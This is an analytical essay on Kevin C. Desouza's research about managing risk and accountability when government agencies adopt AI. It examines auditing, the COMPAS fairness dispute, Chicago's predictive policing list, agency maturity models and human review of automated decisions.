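# Kevin C. Desouza on risk management and accountability for public-sector AI

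## Who Kevin Desouza is and the questions he raised first, 2016 to 2018

Kevin C. Desouza is a scholar of information systems, the study of how organisations use computing, and writes about how national and local government agencies adopt artificial intelligence. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, lists him in its profile *Kevin C. Desouza* as professor of business, technology and strategy at the Queensland University of Technology in Australia and a nonresident senior fellow at Brookings. He has a doctorate in management information systems from the University of Illinois at Chicago and formerly held tenured posts at Arizona State University, Virginia Tech and the University of Washington. His usual co-author is Gregory Dawson, who taught at Arizona State's business school in these years and had earlier been a partner in PricewaterhouseCoopers' government consulting practice.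 Desouza publishes on this subject mainly on the Brookings website and through the IBM Center for The Business of Government, which produces reports for public managers.

IBM sells AI to governments. *Building future ready governments*, from the IBM Institute for Business Value, promotes the company's "AI and hybrid cloud solutions" to agencies in fields from tax to national security, and in a more recent paper IBM warned government executives that "inaction is an unacceptable risk". The IBM Center commissioned Desouza's 2018 report on AI in government and helped fund a joint article that followed. The Center's executive director, Daniel Chenok, wrote a 2020 article with Desouza and Dawson, and a partner in IBM's consulting business co-signed the foreword to Desouza's *Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2021). In that report Desouza cited an IBM survey in which 87 percent of government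 executives agreed that cognitive computing was disruptive. IBM's *Mission: Possible!* gives the same figure, but only for officials already familiar with cognitive computing, who were probably keener on it than their colleagues. Brookings also has donors in the industry. It disclosed gifts from Google, Microsoft and Facebook beneath its commentaries on AI, and added that no donation had influenced the findings.

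### How the systems learn

Until about 2020, Desouza called the technology "cognitive computing systems", meaning software that learns from data and human interaction and offers recommendations. IBM promoted its own products under the same term, and *How can cognitive computing improve public services?*, a commentary he co-wrote for Brookings in October 2016, used a definition from IBM researchers.

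Desouza, Dawson and Chenok (2020), in *Business Horizons*, use examples from government to explain the two basic ways such a system can learn. In supervised learning, people label every record in a training set with the right answer. To build a fraud detector, an agency labels each past case as fraudulent or honest, and the software searches for attributes that separate the two groups. It might find that people from one university commit fraud more often than people from another, and it would then count that attribute against new applicants. In unsupervised learning, the records have no labels. The software groups similar records, and a person works out what the groups mean. A state might discover that it has few retirees and many families with young children, and use that to decide whether to put money into schools or services for the elderly.

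The fraud example also shows how flawed data produce flawed decisions. The software learns about fraud only from the labels. Suppose investigators had always looked harder at graduates of one university. More of those graduates would be labelled "fraudulent", and the software would treat the university as a sign of fraud. Its scores would then send investigators back to the same people, whose cases would supply the next round of labels. This could happen without anyone intending to be unfair. The 2016 commentary warned that methods for detecting such bias in advance were limited, and that hardly anyone inspected the algorithms from an ethical or policy perspective.

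An AI system can also receive bad data after it is in use. In 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report that President Obama had been injured at the White House, and share prices plunged. *Learning from public sector experimentation with artificial intelligence*, a 2017 Brookings commentary, attributes the fall to trading algorithms reacting to the false news. In a co-written 2018 article, Desouza put the loss at $136 billion in three minutes but blamed people on the trading floor who believed the tweet. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and only the first supports a point about AI.

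### Three degrees of autonomy

How much harm a flawed system can do to citizens depends partly on how much control humans keep over it. Augmented AI advises a human who decides. In Cincinnati, an analytics system advises the fire department's dispatcher whether to have a patient treated on the spot or taken to hospital, based on the type of call, the location, the weather and similar past calls. Semiautonomous AI acts within goals that humans set. Hong Kong's Mass Transit Railway has a system close to this, which assigns about 2,600 engineering tasks a week among about 10,000 workers and, according to the 2016 commentary, saves about two days a week. Fully autonomous AI acts without human intervention. A modest example is a chatbot at a government help desk in North Carolina, which answers simple, repetitive questions, mostly about resetting passwords, while staff handle the rest.

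Real systems do not always fit one of these descriptions. The example Desouza and his co-authors cite most often is Hong Kong's Immigration Department, which uses algorithms to sort visa, passport and residency applications into clear approvals, clear refusals and uncertain cases. In Brookings' *Disrupting work and workers in the age of cognitive computing systems*, Desouza, Dawson and Bryce Santiago, a graduate student at Arizona State, wrote that a visa officer then reviews the material and decides. BigDATAwire's *Job Worries Grow as AI Shifts to Public Sector* (2017), reporting on that post a few days later, described officers as reviewing only the questionable applications. In the 2018 article, Desouza and his co-authors wrote that an officer reviews every application, gives the software's sorting a "sanity check" and makes the final decision. The system is augmented AI if officers look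 at every file, but if they look only at the uncertain ones, software is in effect refusing people entry to Hong Kong. The algorithm could be the same in both cases, so an outsider cannot judge how much risk an applicant bears from a description of the software alone.

### Four questions from Brookings

Desouza's early agenda comes from *Key public policy issues for cognitive computing systems*, a joint commentary published by Brookings. Its latest dated reference is to a White House report of December 2016, which places it around the start of 2017. Desouza and his co-authors thought the technology had already benefited the public. In South Bend, Indiana, for example, a cognitive computing system found better routes for untreated wastewater, and the city avoided large fines and a $120 million overhaul. But they said it had received little attention in law and public policy, and that government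 was falling behind as it had with drones and self-driving cars. They posed four questions and promised separate posts on them over the next few weeks.

They asked how to audit these systems for safety, "particularly when used to automate functions rather than simply augment human actors". An algorithmic audit checks a system's data, logic and results for error or bias. It may be the only review of a decision that software makes alone, whereas a dispatcher or visa officer who makes the decision gives each case at least a brief second look. In 2017 agencies had little idea how to conduct such an audit, and the trade magazine FCW (2017) described the auditability of machine decisions as one of the biggest obstacles to using AI in government.

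Another question was when a system that is still learning is ready for deployment. With ordinary software, an agency specifies what it wants, tests what the supplier delivers and signs it off. The 2016 commentary had called this approach obsolete, because a learning system "is never completely built" and keeps changing as it receives data and feedback. Since a test result describes the system only on the day of the test, an agency has to decide how well the system must perform before deployment and how long to rely on the result.

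The question on disclosure covered both the use of a system and its algorithms, especially when the system acts "contrary to expectations". These are separate disclosures, since an agency can tell applicants that software sorts their files without revealing how, or show an inspector the code without telling applicants anything. The 2016 commentary had asked developers to open their systems for inspection, but conceded that this went against how they worked at the time.

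The last question was how to build "early warning systems" that detect when a cognitive computing system starts to fail. Such failures are harder to notice than a server crash, because a model that has drifted still produces plausible recommendations in the usual format and with the usual confidence.

The later Brookings posts covered other subjects. *Disrupting work and workers*, from late April 2017, was about jobs. *Learning from public sector experimentation* was closer to the question of deployment. It advised that a tool needs enough training data, drawn from a representative sample, before anyone can use it with confidence. This advice sets a condition for starting a test but doesn't define what result a tool must achieve to pass.

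### The 2018 report and its companion article

Desouza's first long treatment of the subject was *Delivering Artificial Intelligence in Government*, a report he wrote alone. It came out on 28 February 2018, while he was still at Arizona State. He defined AI in government as all work on cognitive computing and machine learning, from design to evaluation, that aims to improve how public agencies run. The report covers the planning and deployment of AI, then the challenges agencies face, and ends with a maturity model, a scale of successive levels of organisational capability. He revised the model in 2021. The IBM Center for The Business of Government's launch post for the report, *How Can Agencies Effectively Implement Artificial Intelligence?* (2018), divides his advice into technology and data, workforce, and risk management.

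According to the IBM Center's summary of Desouza's report, his advice on risk is that agencies should develop AI that augments human decision-making and follow "ethical imperatives around transparency, security, auditability, and citizen involvement". Compared with the Brookings questions, this advice makes auditing and disclosure duties, but it gives no method for either. The list does not include readiness or early warning.

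Desouza, Lena Waizenegger and Dawson (2018) describe the methods in *9 Recommendations for Designing, Developing, Deploying, and Refining Cognitive Computing Systems*, published the following month in a business technology journal. They cite the report and draw on talks that Desouza gave in 2016. They base their advice on more than two dozen systems but do not list them or explain how they chose them, so the recommendations reflect professional experience rather than the results of a test.

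The article gives its fullest answer on readiness. An agency should first put a system into a training mode, where it works in a controlled setting on the same tasks as human staff. Staff compare its outputs with their own for accuracy, validity and speed, and correct its errors so that it can learn from them. For riskier projects, the article recommends keeping the existing system running in parallel as a safeguard and a benchmark. When performance meets "the required criteria", the organisation can let the system act autonomously. The procedure is usable, but each organisation has to set the criteria itself, and the standard for comparison is what human staff would have done. A system that refuses one group of applicants too readily will therefore pass if past officers did the same.

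Many agencies have yet to face that decision. The OECD's *Implementation challenges that hinder the strategic use of AI in government* describes government projects that have not moved beyond pilots and proofs of concept. It cites a British parliamentary committee, which found in 2025 that the government had "no systematic mechanism for bringing together learning from pilots". Parallel running produces evidence about one system in one office, and at least in Britain, other offices had no reliable way to learn from it.

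The article also partly explains what augmenting human decisions would involve, but Desouza's positions on this are in tension. Experts with different backgrounds should train the system, so that it does not absorb one trainer's bias, and an expert must be able to override it, as a pilot can take over from the autopilot. But experts should also accept the system's recommendation "unless there is evidence to suspect that the recommendation is unacceptable". The recommendation therefore stands by default, and an override depends on somebody noticing that something is wrong. The deployment procedure also ends in autonomy, and in the April 2017 post Desouza, Dawson and Santiago had written that these technologies would at first augment work but "no doubt eventually replace human workers". The joint pieces thus seem to treat augmentation more as a stage that agencies pass through, while the report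 treats it as a principle.

For auditability, the article recommends regular checks, especially when an organisation scales a system up or moves it to a new setting. It gives three cases that periodic audits could have caught earlier: software trained on Google News articles that linked men with programming and women with homemaking, Google advertisements for highly paid jobs that women saw far less often than men, and a Google image tool that labelled black people as gorillas. All three concern bias in a private company's technology, and outside researchers found the first two. The cases therefore support opening systems to outsiders at least as strongly as they support scheduled internal audits. The article does not explain what an auditor should measure. Two years later, Desouza, Dawson and Chenok acknowledged that few standards existed for auditing an algorithm, and that a company might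 have to reveal trade secrets to an auditor.

The nine recommendations cover transparency less well. Desouza, Waizenegger and Dawson observe that very few people know how these algorithms work, but the audits they recommend inform the organisation, and none of the recommendations deals with telling the public that a system is in use. So although Desouza now called transparency an ethical imperative, the Brookings question about disclosure was little closer to an answer in 2018 than it had been a year earlier.

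The article calls for constant monitoring to give early warning of problems. Its main evidence is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and was posting racist and Nazi statements within about 24 hours. Tay shows that a system can go wrong through learning after release, but it is a poor guide for an immigration or benefits office because it failed in public. A wrongly refused visa is visible mainly to the person refused, who cannot know whether a hundred others were refused for the same bad reason. An agency's early warning system would need some way to collect those cases, and the article does not propose one.

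Security is the most straightforward item on Desouza's list. Attackers can hijack autonomous systems, and because these systems exchange information with others, one compromise can cause failures elsewhere. The article recommends that organisations actively monitor their systems and strengthen security each time they refine them.

Neither the four Brookings questions nor the nine recommendations address citizen involvement. The questions all concern what an agency or developer should do. Under the recommendations, domain experts train the system, employees suggest prototypes, and developers and experts audit the data, but the people whose applications the system sorts have no role.

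## 2020: Why AI risk differs between government and business

The nine recommendations of 2018 applied to organisations in general. Two years later, in the *Business Horizons* article *Designing, developing, and deploying artificial intelligence systems*, Desouza, Dawson and Chenok (2020) asked what is particular to government. They drew on six years of work with AI systems in public, private and nonprofit organisations. The IBM Center for The Business of Government republished the article in three parts in January and February 2020.

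They give five reasons why public projects are harder. A public project must address policy, legal, social and economic questions that a company can sometimes avoid. It must advance the public good and deliver public value, which means a programme's benefit to society, including fairness and the rule of law as well as efficiency. Its stakeholders want more than savings, and their goals may conflict. Its decisions must be transparent and fair, which makes the system more complex to build. Taxpayers fund the project, so it faces regular scrutiny that companies generally escape.

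The authors concede that each of these pressures also exists outside government and that only the combination is unique to it. Dawson made a sharper distinction in an interview for the W. P. Carey School of Business' *When the government uses AI*. He said Moderna and Pfizer could close their laboratory doors and come out with a vaccine, whereas the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to work in the open. But the two companies had to give the FDA their trial data before they could sell their vaccines, so regulation can impose on a private firm much of the scrutiny that Dawson associates with government.

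### Risk against value

Some of the agencies that the authors studied rate projects as high or low on risk and on value, and use the ratings to choose outside partners. A chatbot that resets passwords would be low on both, while software that decides who receives a disability benefit could be high on both. In the article's design section, as republished by the IBM Center for The Business of Government, the authors write that governments naturally try to minimise risk, while companies are more likely to put value first.

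They base this on their experience and offer no figures, but the general idea has support elsewhere. *Business Risk Management in Government*, a paper from the London School of Economics, notes that most business approaches define risk by its effect on shareholder value, for which government has no exact equivalent. An agency therefore has no common unit for measuring an unfair refusal, whereas a company can express a lawsuit, a delay and a lost customer in terms of shareholder value.

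A weakness of the table is that "risk" can mean several things. When an agency chooses a partner, it mainly means the chance that the project will fail or cost too much, but when the authors return to the table to discuss an algorithm's quality, it means the chance that the system will make a bad decision. Reducing one risk can increase another. An agency that refuses every doubtful claim lowers its own risk of paying the wrong people but raises the risk that someone entitled to help goes without.

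### What a wrong decision costs

Desouza and his coauthors conclude that agencies need to evaluate the data and the algorithm more thoroughly before deployment as the risk of a bad decision rises. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a shop's recommendation software and a benefit office's eligibility software each handle 100,000 cases a year and get 5 percent of them wrong. The shop shows 5,000 customers something they don't want and loses perhaps $2 of profit on each, or $10,000 in total. The office wrongly refuses 5,000 people a benefit worth, say, $3,000 a year, or $15 million in total. If another round of testing costs $200,000 and halves the errors, the shop should skip it because it would save only $5,000, but the office should pay for it because it would save claimants $7.5 million.

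The difference is greater than the dollar amounts show. A customer ignores the bad recommendation and clicks on something else, which also gives the software feedback. A refused claimant may fall behind on the rent, has no rival agency to apply to, and provides no feedback without appealing. In the office's accounts, the $15 million also looks like a saving rather than a loss, so an agency that judged the system by efficiency alone could conclude that it was working well. The authors' insistence on public value makes the agency count losses that fall on other people.

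The example also suggests that risk depends more on how much harm a wrong decision can do than on whether a government or a business makes it. A bank that wrongly refuses a mortgage does more harm than a public library that recommends a book the reader dislikes. Government differs mainly because it makes so many decisions that can do serious harm, often about people who cannot go elsewhere.

### COMPAS and two standards of fairness

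Testing for bias requires a standard of fairness, which makes the rule difficult to apply. The authors give the example of an AI system that overstated black defendants' risk of committing future crimes, compared with white defendants. The description matches COMPAS, a score sold by Northpointe that US judges use in decisions about bail and sometimes sentencing.

The finding comes from *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* by ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom. Its reporters obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, for 2013 and 2014 and matched them with criminal records. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, and treated any score above "low" as a prediction that the person would reoffend. Their comparison of errors covered 7,214 defendants.

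| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of non-reoffenders labelled higher risk (false positive rate) | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Share of reoffenders labelled low risk (false negative rate) | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Share of those labelled higher risk who reoffended | 63% | 59% |
| Share of the whole group who reoffended (base rate) | 51% | 39% |

ProPublica relied on the top two rows. Northpointe used the third to reply that among defendants labeled high-risk, similar proportions of each race went on to reoffend, so the label meant the same thing for everyone. ProPublica answered that defendants see it very differently, particularly those the software wrongly marks as future criminals. A decade later, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) still describes both sides as right, because they measured different things.

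No redesign could have satisfied both of them. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved this with a short piece of algebra. Let *p* be a group's base rate, FPR its false positive rate and FNR its false negative rate. Let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of people labelled high-risk who do reoffend. As a fraction of the whole group, the people whom the software flags correctly number *p* × (1 − FNR), and those whom it flags wrongly number (1 − *p*) × FPR. The ratio of wrong flags to correct ones must equal (1 − PPV) / PPV. Rearranging gives:

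FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose the label is right 60 percent of the time for both races, since Northpointe's standard requires equal accuracy, and the software misses 35 percent of reoffenders in each group. With reoffending rates of 51 percent for black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants, the formula gives false positive rates of about 45 and 28 percent, respectively. To lower the black false positive rate to 28 percent while keeping the label right 60 percent of the time, the software would have to miss many more black reoffenders.

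In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a closely related result for scores that express a probability. The only exceptions are perfect prediction and equal base rates. Their theorem applies to any method of assigning risk, so a court cannot avoid the conflict by returning to human judgement.

The base rates are open to dispute. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identifies a mistake in the reporters' dataset that raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. Correcting it changes the bottom two rows of the table but has little effect on the error rates that ProPublica complained about. A deeper problem is that the data record arrests, not crimes. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) argue that rearrest data exaggerate racial differences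 in actual risk, that models like COMPAS make the bias in the data worse, and that a fairness constraint can therefore correct an error instead of reducing accuracy. Their argument weakens the excuse that unequal error rates merely reflect unequal offending, though it doesn't refute the proof, which holds for any recorded outcome. But as they acknowledge, nobody has reliable data on who commits crimes, so the share of the 12-point gap that comes from policing is unknown.

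An agency could follow the rule proposed by Desouza and his co-authors, test COMPAS as thoroughly as the stakes demand, and still get two opposite answers. Somebody has to decide beforehand which kind of unfairness matters more, and that is a policy choice. Desouza and his co-authors cite Chouldechova's paper, but only to support the general point that public systems need to be fair. Dawson later said of bias in government algorithms, "If done correctly, you can remove all the biases." By the proof, this is wrong wherever base rates differ and prediction is imperfect.

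### The Chicago list

The article's other policing example is an algorithm that Chicago used to identify the people most likely to be involved in a shooting. Desouza and colleagues write that the city wanted to stop these people from buying firearms. They add that the RAND Corporation, a research institute, showed that the algorithm's output was less effective than a most-wanted list and targeted innocent citizens.

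RAND's *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated only the first version of the list, which named 426 people in March 2013. The model counted how often a person had been arrested together with someone who later became a homicide victim, or with an associate of such a victim. Police commanders received the names with almost no instructions. The researchers checked whether the city's monthly homicides fell after the list appeared. They also compared the people on the list with a weighted group of similar people not on it, drawn from 17,754 former arrestees with links to homicide victims.

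Homicides fell by about four a month, but the decline had begun before the list existed. People on the list were no less likely than the comparison group to become victims of a shooting or homicide. They were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, though that figure is based on only nine arrests of people on the list. Police told the researchers that officers looked through the list for suspects when a shooting occurred. Three of the city's 405 homicide victims in the following year were on the list.

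Saunders and colleagues did not compare the list with a most-wanted list, mention gun purchases, or test the validity of the model's predictions. The phrases seem to come from the news story that the article cites, The Verge's *Chicago's predictive policing tool just failed a major test* (2016). It called the list "not even as effective as a most wanted list" and described a hope of keeping likely shooters from "picking up a gun", which the *Business Horizons* article changed to buying one. Dawson's later charge of racial profiling also needs qualification. About 77 percent of the people on the list were African-American, but so were about 77 percent of the former arrestees in the comparison pool. The first model used only arrest links, so any bias in the list probably came from the arrests.

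Better evidence against the program appeared the day before the IBM Center posted the first part of the article. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) reports that the police shut the program down on 1 November 2019, after it had received $3.8 million in federal grants. By 2018 the list had grown from 426 people to 399,412. Anyone arrested in the previous four years received a score, even if the offence was minor or there was no conviction, while a gunshot victim with no arrest record received none. The police did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019. One district commander believed that about 95 percent of the people with scores were gang members or associates, but police records confirmed this for 16 percent.

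This is hard to reconcile with the claim that agencies minimise risk. The Chicago police put successive versions into use, and nobody evaluated versions 2 to 5. The police did consider the risk of failing to prevent a shooting, but they paid much less attention to what a false score could do to the person given it. The contrast between government and business works better as advice about how agencies should behave than as a description of how they do.

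### Audits after deployment

Chicago also shows why testing a system before launch is not enough. By the time RAND published its evaluation of version 1, the police were already using version 5, which they said was much better. In the article's section on deployment, which the IBM Center for The Business of Government republished, the authors argue for algorithmic audits of systems already in use, because software that keeps learning can, like Tay, learn from the wrong data. The Chicago scores, however, went wrong because they stayed the same while people's lives changed, so an audit has to examine how an agency uses a system as well as its code.

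The shortage of standards, one of the obstacles to auditing that the authors name, has eased somewhat. The US standards institute NIST now points agencies to an accountability framework from the Government Accountability Office, and lists questions such as what testing an organisation has done to find errors and limitations. Such a question can reveal that an agency has done no testing, but it doesn't specify what results would be good enough. Murphy and Matthews (2026) find in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* that risk assessment in industry still relies heavily on subjective judgement.

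The COMPAS dispute shows that trade secrets hinder an auditor much more in explaining a disparity than in finding one. Northpointe gave reporters the basics of its formula but withheld the specific calculations as proprietary, according to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*. New York City met similar limits when it legislated on its own algorithms. An early draft of the law would have made agencies publish their source code and let the public run simulations with their own data, but the council dropped this and set up a task force instead. ProPublica was still able to measure COMPAS's error rates without the formula, because it needed only the scores, the later arrests and Florida's strong open-records law. An agency that keeps good records of outcomes can therefore do a useful audit even if the supplier refuses to cooperate.

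The authors note that auditing tools may detect bias without removing it. They describe one, released by a New York start-up in 2018, that shows developers when an algorithm systematically disadvantages people with a certain trait. After the COMPAS dispute, this limit looks less like a defect, because automatically "removing" bias would require a choice between equal error rates across groups and labels that mean the same thing for each group, and the agency would not see that choice being made.

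Desouza and his coauthors give an example of a successful audit that is less reassuring than they suggest. A company grades the maintenance of rental buildings from complaints that tenants phone in to the city, and sells landlords a certificate for $100 to $1,000 a year. An outside examiner reviewed the program's logic and found it fair. But a fair formula can still give a badly kept building a good grade if its tenants are afraid to complain or don't know the number.

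### Can an agency be too careful?

Like the article, current guidance recommends matching checks to stakes, but it is less supportive of general caution. The OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* recommends safeguards in proportion to risk. It describes a US policy of April 2025 requiring federal agencies to apply minimum risk practices to "high-impact AI", in proportion to the expected risk. Under such a policy, an agency would treat a password chatbot and a benefit system differently. That is close to the balanced assessment of risk and value that Desouza and his co-authors attributed to companies.

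The OECD also wants to counteract risk aversion among officials. It suggests guidance that encourages experienced staff to use their judgement and acknowledges that AI, like any human action, "cannot be risk free". The 2020 contrast between government and business therefore now mainly describes a habit that governments are under pressure to change.

Adopting too little AI can do harm. Suppose that staff in the invented benefit office had been wrongly refusing 8,000 people a year, and that the software would wrongly refuse 5,000. Each year of delay would then cost claimants $9 million. The loss would be no smaller for coming from a familiar procedure, but a risk table that lists only the dangers of the new system omits it.

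But the argument depends on knowing that the software is better, and often nobody does. The OECD itself quotes the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, on the "surprising lack of evidence on the effectiveness and impact of AI tools". The OECD advises governments to start from the problem and to accept that AI may not be the answer. On RAND's evidence, Chicago's first list may have helped police find suspects but did not measurably reduce shootings, so a department that declined to copy it would have missed only that possible help. The case for faster adoption and the case for caution therefore both require comparing the system's errors, and who bears them, with those of the staff it would assist or replace.

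## 2021 and 2022: Oversight inside the agency

An agency needs usable records, people who can analyse them and a manager who has to act on the result if it is to compare a system's errors with those of the staff the system would replace. Desouza revised his maturity model so that agencies could judge whether they had these things, and published the revision in *Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector*, a 2021 report he wrote alone for the IBM Center.

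The model rates an agency on six elements. The three technical elements are its data, its computing systems and its analytical capacity (mostly the skills of its staff). The three organisational elements are innovation climate (willingness to try new things), governance and ethical frameworks, and "strategic visioning" (leaders' plans and the money behind them). Each element has five levels. At the first level (ad hoc), a few enthusiasts tinker without a plan. Next come controlled pilots (experimentation), a first set of working projects (planning and deployment), repeatable processes across departments (scaling and learning) and routine use throughout the agency (enterprise-wide transformation).

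One of Desouza's examples shows how an agency can gradually give AI harder work. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics collects injury reports from about 200,000 businesses a year and has to code each one. In 2014 it used software only for occupation codes, the easiest ones, and the software assigned 5 percent of all codes. By 2016 the software assigned nearly half, including harder ones, and was more accurate than human coders. The bureau could start with little risk because a wrong code slightly distorts a statistic but does not harm the injured worker.

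### The weakest element sets the level

Under Desouza's rule, an agency's overall level is that of its weakest element. Suppose an agency numbers the levels 1 to 5 and gives itself 4 for data, 4 for computing systems, 3 for analytical capacity, 3 for innovation climate, 1 for governance and 4 for strategy. Its average is about 3.2, but its overall level is 1 because of governance. Hiring more analysts would raise the average but not the overall level. Raising governance to 3 would bring the agency to level 3.

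The rule prevents good technology from hiding poor governance, but it also hides differences between agencies at the same level, so managers need to see all six scores. An agency that scores 1 on everything is at level 1, but it has hardly any AI that could harm anyone. The agency in the example is also at level 1, and it is much more dangerous because it has capable systems and nobody accountable for them.

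Desouza supports the model with the case of an unnamed agency he studied. The agency spent heavily on a data science unit, which built two AI systems, but it did not put similar effort into an ethical framework for using the data. It never deployed either system, and he counts the money as wasted. The case fits the rule, but it is a fairly mild example of the problem because the systems never reached the public. Chicago's police, by contrast, used their risk scores and left most versions unevaluated. In another of Desouza's cases, a city planned to automate routine office tasks without preparing its staff. It abandoned the project, and morale fell because employees feared that software would replace them.

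Desouza built the model over three years of research projects, starting from the 2018 version. He showed a revision to public-sector professionals who had deployed information systems, changed it after their comments, and then sent it to a final group of executives, academics and consultants. These reviewers could say whether the model matched their experience, but the process did not include comparing agencies' levels with how their AI projects turned out. That would require scoring a set of agencies first and later counting the abandoned projects and wrongful decisions at each level. His warning that an agency which neglects an element is "almost certain" to see poor outcomes is therefore a professional judgement. The IBM Center's magazine printed an excerpt from Desouza's model in 2024, with the same elements and levels and no evidence on outcomes.

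An agency could also score itself too generously, because it would normally do its own rating and the model describes each level in words such as "limited" and "sporadic". In 2020 Desouza, Dawson and Chenok observed that organisations struggle to assess their own capabilities candidly, and that this is harder in government because many managers have spent their careers there and have little to compare it with.

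Nili, Desouza and Yigitcanlar (2022) presented the public sector's experience to software engineers in *What Can the Public Sector Teach Us About Deploying Artificial Intelligence Technologies?*, published in the magazine IEEE Software. Alireza Nili had assisted with the research for the 2021 report.

### Who answers for a system at each level

Desouza expects governance frameworks to assign responsibility for AI, and ethical frameworks to reduce bias, discrimination and harm. When a system causes harm, he adds, the frameworks can help provide "recourse mechanisms to compensate victims". The table at the end of his report describes the agency's attitude to risk and how its governance grows.

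| Level | Who is accountable for AI | State of the rules | What weighs most in decisions to adopt AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc | Nobody | None | Risk, which seems unacceptable |
| Experimentation | Pilot teams only | Preliminary ethical rules, mostly borrowed from other projects | Risk |
| Planning and deployment | Project teams, unevenly | Formal rules that staff follow sporadically | Cost |
| Scaling and learning | Specific departments | Mandatory rules, with some training | Potential benefits |
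| Enterprise-wide transformation | One department that coordinates the whole agency | Mandatory rules that the agency regularly updates, with widespread training | A balance of risks, costs and benefits |

Desouza recommends steps an agency can take to reach higher levels. An agency at the ad hoc level should set up a taskforce to oversee its first project and hear employees' concerns. To move beyond experimentation, it should establish clear accountability and continuously test and audit the system's performance. It should then revise its frameworks based on what it has learned. At the top level, it should train everyone who uses the frameworks and show little tolerance for people who try to get round them.

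Neither the table nor the recommendations mention compensation again, so an agency could reach the highest level without any means of paying someone its software had wrongly refused. Desouza asks for checks on data quality from the start, but guidelines for resolving bias in data first appear at the scaling level, after the agency has started using its first systems.

The last column of the table has a similar problem, because risk and cost become "less of a factor" at the scaling level, just as each system reaches more people. If software wrongly refuses 1 percent of applicants, it harms 10 people in a pilot with 1,000 applicants but 1,000 people in a programme with 100,000. Experience may make errors rarer, and Desouza restores a balanced view at the top level. But his 2020 rule, that agencies should evaluate a system more thoroughly as the stakes rise, implies that they should pay more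 attention to risk during expansion.

### Too cautious and too lax

Desouza complains that agencies stress risk so much that they discard new ideas before considering them properly, and that the ideas that survive tend to be safe and small. Yet he also says that most agencies lack basic controls. He notes that this is odd, since one might expect an agency preoccupied with the dangers of data to have strict procedures, but he more often found no governance framework at all.

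An agency can reject AI projects and still have employees who use AI without approval. Without a procedure for deciding which uses are acceptable and on what conditions, a manager who receives a proposal is safest saying no, and an employee who expects a refusal may go ahead without asking. Desouza describes both problems at the ad hoc level, where the agency sees AI projects as unacceptably risky and people deploy AI "in the shadows". On this reading, better governance would let agencies approve more projects as well as stop bad ones. He does not say how many agencies fit the description, so it is hard to tell how common the combination is.

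Unofficial AI use has since become much easier. Desouza's enthusiasts were hobbyists who could build something, and he advised agencies to find them, encourage them and hold hackathons. Now anyone can paste a citizen's file into a chatbot. Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan (2026) report in *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations* that British civil servants were already using such tools widely when the Cabinet Office warned them in 2023 not to enter sensitive data. They argue that the IT, security, legal and procurement units each have a defined mandate but none covers AI use by frontline staff, so no unit is accountable when something goes wrong. They base this on a literature review and have yet to validate it with interviews and case studies. They want it to guide a new maturity model, this one for cybersecurity.

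### Renting and building

Desouza thinks agencies are too inclined to build their own AI systems. He believes the results are often worse than what they could get elsewhere, because development takes so long, and that building is often infeasible for an agency that wants the latest technology. He contrasts agencies with the private sector, which mostly rents. Advising agencies to rent also serves IBM's commercial interests.

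A year earlier, however, Desouza and Dawson had warned that organisations need enough technical skill of their own to "investigate, fix, and learn from" the systems they deploy, and that too much outsourcing makes later support costly. Desouza returns to this near the end of the 2021 report, where he recalls the outsourcing of data centres in the 1990s and tells agencies to keep some development in-house so that they do not depend wholly on vendors. But he gives this advice when discussing the move from deployment to scaling. By then, an agency that has rented its first systems will have signed the contracts and may have nobody who can question the supplier.

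Later research gives more support to the warning than to the complaint. According to *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), most child welfare systems lack the resources to develop AI and often buy it from private companies. Restrictive contracts can make it hard for caseworkers to learn about the model, and caseworkers may come to rely on it too much. At least in welfare, a fondness for building AI in-house hardly seems to be the main problem. Salahuddin and colleagues add that existing rules for suppliers assume that agencies acquire software, but agencies now often subscribe to a model that runs on the vendor's computers. If the vendor changes that model, the agency's earlier tests no longer describe the system it is using.

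ProPublica's work on COMPAS showed that an agency can investigate a model without having built it. But an agency that rents a model needs staff who can analyse its own records, and a contract that gives it access to the model's outputs and notice of changes. Employing these staff costs less than employing a development team, and their skills are the ones that matter most to a person the system has wrongly refused.

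### Does human review work?

Much of Desouza's case for accountability depends on keeping a human in the loop, meaning that a person reviews or makes a decision that an AI system has informed. His example is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law. He explains that it generally bans decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing someone a loan or entry to a country. Decisions are exempt if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Any one of these is enough, although Desouza's wording makes the last two sound like a joint condition. Even where automation is allowed, the law requires safeguards, which can include the right to obtain human intervention.

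The ban covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, so an agency can try to avoid it by having an official approve every output, even if the official never disagrees with one. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on that score. Under the ruling, the software's actual influence on a decision matters, as well as whether a person approves it.

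Desouza conceded that there was "a lack of robust studies" of how algorithms affect the people who use them to make decisions. This was a large gap in his argument, because his report presents several systems as successes partly for the time they save. At the US Department of Health and Human Services, for instance, AI cut the time needed to assess a grant application's risk from as much as eight hours to about 15 minutes, but he does not say how much checking an analyst can still do in that time.

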